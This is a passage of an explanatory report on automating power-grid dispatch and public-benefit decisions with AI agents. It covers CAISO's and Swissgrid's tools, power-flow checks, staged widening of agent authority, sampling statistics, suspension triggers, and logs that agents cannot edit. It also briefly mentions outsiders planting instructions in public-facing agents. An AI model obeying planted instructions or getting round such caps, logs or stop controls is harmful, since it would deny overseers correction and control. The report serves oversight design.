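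The evaluation received funding from AI4REALNET, an EU research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. The project studies three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. By September 2025 it had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, and had built programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*. It tests mainly in simulation, which is the right place to let an AI controller fail, but an agent that does well there can still meet conditions on a real grid that the simulator's designers left out.

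The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) is trying language models on paperwork. Each day it processes hundreds of requests to take lines or power stations out of service, and staff check each one against records and procedures. One agent in its pilot, called Genie, picks out keywords and flags discrepancies. Another finds similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries. Latitude Media reported that in July 2025 staff were testing four agents one at a time and CAISO was still measuring how long a review took without them.

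CAISO's own account, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, says that operators "will retain final decision authority" and that suggestions are advisory, but it gives no results. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* still called the tool a pilot. The only figure comes from OATI, the company that makes Genie. Its *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* says CAISO reported that the platform analyses more than 500 requests for the next day. This figure shows how much the agents process, but not how often their flags are correct.

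Time saved, the first measure CAISO chose, isn't enough either, because an agent can make a review quicker by overlooking a conflict between requests. For example, two companies might ask to close two lines on the same day when each closure is safe only if the other line stays open. CAISO could plant such pairs among old requests and count how many its staff find with and without Genie. Reviewers have a day or more for this work, so there is no physical reason to let the agents approve a closure alone.

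### An autopilot in Switzerland

Swissgrid has gone further than NESO, TenneT or CAISO by letting software activate balancing energy without human approval. Its Optimizer Autopilot predicts how much balancing energy the country will need, then picks and activates the cheapest offers. Operators are on the loop, watching the grid and regularly checking the results. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes the tool as AI.

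Swissgrid's AI system began as an adviser that staff rarely used. According to Swissgrid (2026), they found it time-consuming and asked why a machine should be better at a job they had done for decades. The company brought in interns to help operate the system and set a shared goal of using it as much as possible. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the adviser into an autopilot.

The usage target is the weakest part of this case. A company deciding whether to automate learns most from an advisory tool when staff feel free to reject its suggestions, because the rejections show where it fails. Managers who want high usage give staff a reason to stop rejecting them. A better measure would have been how often the tool's suggestion turned out cheaper and safer than the operator's own choice.

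Swissgrid says the autopilot has saved tens of millions of francs. It hasn't published how often the tool activates too much or too little, or how often operators step in, so outsiders can't weigh the savings against the errors. The design is still fairly cautious, because the autopilot uses a slower type of reserve first and keeps the faster, automatic reserve for critical situations. If it activates the wrong amount, the automatic reserve can cover the difference.

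Swissgrid could turn that protection into a firm limit. Suppose the automatic reserve can correct an error of up to 400 megawatts in either direction, and the software can raise or lower output by at most *c* megawatts. The worst mistake is to lower output by *c* when the grid needs it raised by *c*, which leaves output 2*c* too low. The cap should therefore be no more than 200 megawatts, and lower still to leave reserve for a power station that fails at the same time.

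### Testing an action before it takes effect

An instruction can match total supply and demand and still overload a line. Operators guard against this with a power-flow simulation, which calculates how much power each line would carry. They follow the n−1 principle, under which the grid must keep working after the loss of any one component. Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2023* calls it an essential rule.

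The simulation starts from a model of the grid as it is now and adds the proposed action. It then removes one line, transformer or power station at a time and recalculates the flows. If any single loss would overload other equipment, the operator's software can reject the action.

The arithmetic for a pair of lines is short. When line A fails, a share *d* of its power moves to line B, so

new flow on B = old flow on B + *d* × old flow on A.

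Suppose a proposed action would put 300 megawatts on line A and 250 on line B, each line can carry 400, and *d* is 0.6. Both lines are well within their limits. But if A failed, B would have to carry 250 + 0.6 × 300 = 430 megawatts, so the action fails the test. An alternative that put 240 megawatts on A and the same 250 on B would pass, because B would have to carry only 394 if A failed.

This simplified calculation, known as DC power flow, is fast enough to cover a large grid. A slower AC calculation then checks the actions that pass, including their effect on voltage. A benchmarking report from NESO found that this two-step method was mature and that every vendor it studied offered it. Only a few operators had begun to use machine learning to choose switching actions, and the tools weren't connected to the operators' control systems.

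Simulation speed still limits how much an operator can test. In a grid with 1,000 components, testing each component's failure takes 1,000 simulations for each proposed action, and testing every pair of failures would take 499,500. TenneT has replaced its software with a platform that runs standard security processes at least ten times faster, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). This allows operators to run checks more often, but it is not fast enough to test every pair of failures.

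The test is a form of runtime assurance, like the conflict monitor at a traffic junction, so it works the same way no matter what proposed the action. An operator who replaced the simulation with a machine-learning model would lose much of that benefit, and the model would probably count as a safety component under the EU's AI Act.

The simulation is only as reliable as its data. On 14 August 2003, when about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost power, the regional coordinator's monitoring software had the wrong status for a line and couldn't reliably show the state of the grid. An analyst corrected the status but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, so nobody had a working check for a crucial part of the afternoon. A system that relies on this kind of check should stop acting alone when the latest successful run is more than a few minutes old.

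Forecasts can also be out of date. Distribution companies often have no live readings from solar panels, so they estimate the output. If they don't update the estimate over a long weekend, it can be very wrong, and if several companies make the same mistake, their errors add up, as Swissgrid (2025) warns. Rerunning the simulation with the same forecast gives the same wrong answer, but comparing the forecast with readings from a few metered solar farms could reveal the error.

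The n−1 principle also does not cover many devices that respond alike. Suppose 60 batteries of 20 megawatts each use the same control software. A simulation that removes one battery at a time would show that the grid can easily lose 20 megawatts, but a faulty update could switch off all 60 and remove 1,200 megawatts. Operators should treat devices that share software as one component in the test, and owners should install updates on a few batteries at a time.

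Data centres already cause this problem. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the US and most of Canada, issued its highest level of alert about large computing loads. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) reports that NERC had seen customers cut their demand by large amounts within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". Data centres switch to backup power to protect their computers, but when many do so at once, the grid suddenly has too much supply. The remedy is to limit how the data centres themselves respond, because neither human approval of dispatch nor a better dispatcher can prevent these sudden drops in demand.

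### How much to automate

NERC's white paper on real-time operations treats AI as support for human operators, who still make the decisions. NERC's standards also require certified people to fill the posts that run the grid. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives operators recommendations so that they can decide faster.

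The best reason for this caution is that the worst days on a grid are unusual. A model trained on ordinary days has had few examples of a storm, a failed line and faulty data occurring together. An operator can phone a power station to ask what is wrong, and may learn something that no sensor has reported. Someone also has to be accountable for a decision to cut off a town's electricity.

Supporters of more automatic control reply that people can no longer keep up even on ordinary days. Swissgrid says that real-time balancing is already too complex for people to analyse, and NESO expects its own operators to reach that point soon. Slow manual dispatch also costs customers money, because an engineer with little time will choose one large gas plant over 25 cheaper batteries. AI4REALNET's researchers include full AI control among the arrangements worth developing, though that isn't evidence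 that it is safe.

Much of this disagreement disappears when the layers are considered separately. NERC can't expect a person to approve frequency response, because the equipment has to act before anyone could read a message about it. Engineers have weeks to review a month's maintenance closures, so few people would let software approve them alone. The remaining dispute is about dispatch, where a person can approve some actions but can't examine them all.

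The hardest objection to automatic dispatch is that operators lose their skills, a long-standing problem in supervisory jobs. An operator who has supervised automatic dispatch for five years may have to balance the grid by hand when the software fails during a storm. Advisory tools don't fully avoid the problem, because an operator who approves instructions in seven-click batches also stops composing them.

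Keeping the old skill alive wouldn't be enough, because NESO's dispatch involves one action every 13 seconds, and even the best engineer couldn't keep up with that by telephone. The fallback has to be simple enough for people to run, such as a list in price order on a separate computer, with telephone calls only to the largest plants. Batteries that lose contact with the control room should follow a schedule agreed beforehand. Operators can then practise the same fallback they would use in a real failure.

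Practising without the software on the live grid is expensive. NESO estimates that a two-hour outage would cost £700,000. If one hour costs half that, a one-hour exercise every month would cost £4.2 million a year. A simulator is much cheaper, and trainers can add the failed sensors and misleading advice that Viebahn and colleagues left out of their test. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, has announced that it will evaluate AI tools with Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre. That centre would be a good place for such exercises.

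On present evidence, an operator can reasonably let software dispatch small amounts of energy without human approval, if the amounts stay under a cap that the automatic reserve can cover and each action passes the power-flow test. The next instruction can usually reverse a mistake, and waiting for approval has real drawbacks. The case for letting software act alone is much weaker for switching actions like those GridOptions recommends, because a wrong switch can overload several lines at once and operators normally have hours to study the plan. People should also stay in charge of restarting the grid after a blackout, because the models describe a working grid and engineers have to find out which parts still work.

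## Widening and withdrawing authority after launch

A grid operator that lets software dispatch small amounts of energy on its own may want to raise the cap a year later. A benefits agency may want to let its software issue grants instead of only drafting them. Both need evidence from the system's own record before they widen its authority, and a quick way to withdraw it.

### Five steps

The table lists five proposed steps and the evidence an agency should have before it moves beyond each one. The steps apply separately to each kind of action, so the same software might issue small grants, with checks on just a sample, but only recommend large ones.

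| Step | What happens | Evidence for going further |
|---|---|---|
| Running unseen | Staff decide as usual, and the software's answers go into a file they don't see | Experienced officials find few errors in a sample from every important group |
| Recommending | Staff see the software's answer, then decide | Staff decide better with the software than without it, and they catch planted errors |
| Acting on approval | The software acts once an official approves | Its proposals were accurate before review, and the limits and stop control work in tests |
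| Acting after a veto period | The software acts after a set delay unless an official objects | Officials open the cases in time, errors stay below the limit, and staff can reverse the action |
| Acting with sampled checks | The software acts at once, and officials check a random sample | None, as this is the last step, but the sampling continues |

While the software runs without staff seeing its output, its agreement with their decisions doesn't prove that it is right, because both can make the same mistake. The sample that officials judge should therefore include cases where the software and staff agreed.

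The agency also has to score the software's proposals as they stood before review. Suppose 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and reviewers correct 60 per cent of those without adding errors of their own. Then 2 per cent of final decisions are wrong. If the agency judged the software by those decisions, it would expect a 2 per cent error rate after removing the reviewers, but the actual rate would be 5 per cent.

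A lack of objections during a veto period is weak evidence by itself, because officials may never have looked at the cases. The agency should record which cases they opened.

Many actions should never reach the last step. The software should never go beyond recommending a benefit refusal, however good its results. Urgent grid instructions have to skip the approval and veto steps, so the operator should start with a very low cap and raise it in stages.

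An agency can also widen a system's authority by changing who uses it and what it can access. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests starting with experienced users, trusted tools and lower-risk internal systems. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants in phases so it could monitor the risks as they grew, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

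### What a clean sample proves

If officials check *n* randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This is the error rate *p* at which the chance of finding no errors, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 5 per cent. A sample of 600 with no errors therefore supports an error rate below 0.5 per cent, and a sample of 30,000 with no errors supports one below 0.01 per cent.

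The true rate may be far lower than the limit. If officials find errors, the limit rises, so the agency needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Sample that supports a rate below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 600 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 950 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1,260 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 1,550 |

A test that uses a small sample and allows no errors will often fail good software. If the true error rate is 0.1 per cent, a sample of 600 cases has only a 55 per cent chance of containing no errors. A test of 1,550 cases that allows up to three errors would pass the same software 93 per cent of the time, and would be just as strict as the 600-case test on software with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent.

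The agency has to fix the sample size and the permitted number of errors before it starts testing. Software with an error rate of 0.5 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 600-case test. If the agency draws a new sample after every failure, the software has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

These limits also assume that the officials who check the sample notice every error. Planting cases with known errors might show that they catch only 70 per cent. A sample of 600 in which they find no errors would then support an error rate below about 0.7 per cent, rather than 0.5 per cent. Checking 30,000 cases at six minutes each takes 3,000 hours, or about two reviewers for a year. That may be worthwhile for a national benefit, but few councils could afford it.

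### Small groups and rare cases

A clean overall sample can hide serious problems in a small group. If 2 per cent of claimants are self-employed, a random sample of 600 will include about 12 of them. Even if all 12 decisions are right, the error rate for self-employed claimants could be as high as 22 per cent.

To support an error rate below 0.5 per cent for self-employed claimants, officials need to check about 600 of their cases without finding an error. If only 300 such claims arrive each year, checking every one will take two years. Until then, the agency can keep requiring an official's approval for those claims and let the software settle the rest. It should do the same for other groups where errors are likely, such as people who apply on paper or through an interpreter. When it combines the results, it must weight each group by its share of all cases.

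A random sample represents only the period it came from. A sample from June, for example, contains no winter storms and no claims from the week when benefit rates change. Results from one period predict later months only if the cases, the law and the software stay much the same.

Sampling can't provide enough evidence about some errors. If one wrong instruction in a million could black out a city, an operator would need three million correct instructions in a row to support a claim that the error rate is lower, and the conditions that cause the error might not occur in any of them. Protection against such errors has to come from caps and independent checks.

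### When to cut authority at once

An agency should widen authority only on strong evidence but reduce it on a plausible sign of trouble.

| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The system breaches a limit | Suspend the action until engineers know how it got past the limit |
| Overrides or complaints jump | Return to approval while officials check a new sample |
| The law changes | Stop automating the affected cases until staff have tested the new rule |
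| The input data changes | Return the affected cases to approval and check them against source documents |
| The model changes | Run the new version unseen, and keep the old one working if it is safe |

The agency needs to decide in advance what counts as a jump in overrides. Suppose officials normally override 20 decisions out of 1,000 each day. On average, chance alone would produce a day with 34 or more overrides less than once a working year, so 34 is a reasonable alarm threshold. A sudden fall is also worth checking, since it may mean staff have stopped reading the cases.

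IMDA recommends matching the response to the severity of the alert. Staff can review minor alerts at a scheduled time, while a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has reviewed it. IMDA's examples of triggers include attempted unauthorised access and too many repeated calls to the same tool. Both can occur before the agent breaches any limit.

False alarms are disruptive because returning thousands of claims to ten officials makes people wait longer for money. The agency can limit the delays by suspending as few automatic grants as possible. If complaints come from self-employed claimants, it can suspend automatic grants to that group and continue them for everyone else.

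Alarms also miss gradual harm. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city platform that coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and police patrols go where earlier patrols recorded the most crime. No single decision looks wrong, so a sample of decisions would pass review. To detect the harm, the city would have to compare results between neighbourhoods over months. Elected officials would have to decide whether the priorities they set were right.

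### A new model needs new evidence

When a supplier replaces the model, the 600 clean cases are no longer a sample of what the system does. The new version may be more accurate on average but still make mistakes the old one didn't.

An agency may not choose when the model behind its AI agent changes. Microsoft replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 Chat as the default model in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, and moved existing agents to the new model, according to *Control 2.6*, a guidance page on GitHub rather than a Microsoft announcement. The page warns that such a change may affect earlier validation results. Changing an agent's instructions or tools can have the same effect, even if the model stays the same.

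To check a new version without repeating all its work, the agency can run the old and new versions on 10,000 stored cases and have officials examine only those where the answers differ. Suppose the versions differ on 300 cases, and officials find that the new version is right in 180, the old one in 90, and neither in 30. The new version makes 90 fewer errors overall, but it gets 90 claimants' cases wrong that the old version got right. If most of those claimants are self-employed, the agency should keep requiring officials to approve decisions for self-employed claimants.

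Stored cases can't show how an agent will behave with live databases or new kinds of claim, so the new version should also run for a while with its output hidden from staff. A very strict testing rule could discourage agencies from installing security updates, so they can install an urgent update immediately and require human approval of the system's actions until they have tested the update.

An agent needs regular testing even if no one changes it. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer at the US Social Security Administration, said in June 2026 that agentic AI is "nondeterministic" and may do unexpected things, according to MeriTalk. He said agencies should keep testing and taking samples after launch, and should check whether outsiders are trying to plant instructions in public-facing systems.

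### Why few appeals prove little

Low appeal and override rates are not enough to show that a system works. Overrides are also rare when reviewers miss most errors, and people who were wrongly refused often don't appeal. If software wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 claimants and 4 per cent of those 500 appeal, the agency receives 20 justified appeals, equal to 0.2 per cent of all claimants, even though 5 per cent were wrongly refused.

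The main measure should be the error rate that officials find when they decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the original decisions. The agency should report this rate separately for each group and for refusals and grants. It can also phone a random sample of refused claimants and read out the facts it relied on, because people who would never have appealed may still correct a mistake, such as a record showing a job they have since left.

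### Who is responsible

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

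The refusal carries the name of a caseworker who had 24 seconds per claim, but someone else chose the software, set the workload and decided which records would appear on the screen. People should be responsible for what they control, so reviewers should answer for how they use the time and evidence they have, and managers should answer for whether both are adequate.

Santoro similarly argues that accountability should start with the officials who authorised a system's priorities, because a reviewer at the end of the process sees the results but not the priorities that shaped them. His article is an opinion piece about a hypothetical city, but Australia's aged care tool is a real example, since its assessors had no authority to change a formula that others had written.

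IMDA suggests that an organisation's leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they can reach, while product teams test and monitor them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users complete their training and report faults. A public body should add one named senior official who can suspend the system at any hour without asking the supplier or waiting for a committee. That official needs a deputy, access to the error figures, and enough staff to run the fallback. Without these, the agency has only shifted blame for failures to a more senior person who has little control over them.

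*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) includes accounts from six German officials of how their agencies oversee digital projects. Three worked for federal agencies, two for states and one for a municipality. Project teams consulted the data protection or security unit when they started a project, added a feature or began to process a new kind of data. Once a unit had approved the system, oversight largely stopped. Few of the agencies had rules on logging or oversight specifically for AI, and only one official mentioned an AI governance body with formal authority.

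The officials often described relations between project and compliance teams as adversarial, and some had scaled back projects before showing them to the compliance unit. Projects went better when experts from several units worked together from the start.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that approval at fixed points can't keep up with agents, which act continually and across departments. They want the departments that use agents to take on much of the daily oversight, with some central coordination. Their study drew on only six officials, all from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated. The officials described existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are an inference. They also said that operational staff had heavy workloads and few digital skills. Giving these staff oversight duties without time or training would put them in the position that Elish describes.

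### Logs, contracts and registers

Investigators can't establish who was responsible without a reliable log. For each action, the log should record the input, the model version, the instructions, the tools the agent called, the output, and the name and decision of any reviewer. A separate system should write the log, and the agent's account should have no permission to edit or delete it. IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and recording whose authority the agent is using. Users generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

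Agents can produce far more log entries than people can read, so the agency should set automatic alerts for serious actions, such as payments and changes to official records, and keep the other entries for audits and appeals. The log will contain personal data, so it needs its own access controls and a deletion date after the appeal deadline.

Much of this depends on the supplier. IMDA advises organisations to settle security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to restrict the agent's use or look elsewhere if the product lacks adequate controls. Santoro wants suppliers to demonstrate those controls before they win the contract. A public body should also secure these terms:

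- advance notice of any change to the model, and the right to stay on the old version during testing
- full access to logs and test results, for the agency, its auditors and tribunals
- the right to suspend the system immediately without paying a penalty
- the return of all data in a form that staff or another supplier can use

The contract term on suspension matters most in an emergency. If switching off the software triggers a large payment to the supplier, the responsible official has a reason to wait for more evidence while the errors continue.

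A public register lets outsiders check whether the agency follows its own rules. Each entry should give the system's current step for each action, the responsible office, the latest error rates with their sample sizes, and any suspension and its cause. If the agency never updates an entry after launch, it could still describe software as "recommending" when the software now issues decisions. Agencies may reasonably withhold details that would help fraudsters, such as the exact threshold for a fraud alert, but this doesn't justify withholding error rates.

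### Keeping the manual procedure alive

An agency can realistically suspend an AI system only if staff can do the work themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that reliance on AI can gradually erode an institution's expertise and make delegation hard to reverse. In the paper's pre-registered experiment, people trusted government more when they read about efficiency gains from AI in routine tasks. Those who learned about the risks of delegation felt less in control and were less supportive of further use. The experiment measured public opinion, so it doesn't show how fast officials lose their skills.

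IMDA points out that agents often take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff learn the job. It recommends identifying the core skills of each post and giving people enough training and practice to keep those skills.

The blind sample can provide some of that practice, because officials decide those cases without the software. If every caseworker takes part, the agency measures accuracy and maintains skills with the same work. The agency should also rehearse a full suspension at least once a year. Ten officials who each decide 66 claims a day can't replace software that handles 10,000, so the rehearsal should test whether they can find the most urgent claims and keep existing payments going.

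### How far guidance lets agents go

Governments published much of their guidance on agents in 2026, and it differs on how much authority to allow them. Singapore launched its framework in January and updated it on 20 May with case studies and advice on third-party agents and systems of several agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework allows agents to do serious work, such as making payments, if people approve high-stakes or irreversible steps. Because people can't continuously oversee every agent's work at scale, it also recommends automatic monitoring and regular audits of the human approvals.

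Six cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are more restrictive in their joint guidance, released on 1 May (CISA, 2026). As republished in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead of automated. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, it recommends deploying agents gradually and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

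Those recommendations are hard to reconcile, because an agent confined to low-risk tasks would have no high-impact actions for anyone to approve. A strict reading of the guidance would keep agents out of benefit claims, since the files are sensitive. A looser reading would let an agent with narrow access prepare a file while an official makes the decision. The strict reading is safer until an agency has tested its access limits against deliberate attacks. The agency can still learn a lot by using agents on public documents.

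Peltier was more optimistic and said that agentic AI was ready for mission use if agencies had strong governance and testing. His example, though, was a chatbot that helps staff find policy documents and links to the source. It had become very popular, but finding a document for a caseworker is a much more modest task than deciding a claim.

*Governing with agentic AI*, by officials from several governments in an OECD working group, says the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for keeping it safe. This gap will probably affect smaller agencies most. The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for US state and local agencies, accepts that small teams may not meet every recommendation. It tells them to prioritise the measures that matter most for their agent's risks, record what they have left out and why, and plan to close the gaps. That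 advice is practical for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but an agency shouldn't let an agent change anyone's payments until it has a way to suspend the agent and a log that the agent can't alter.
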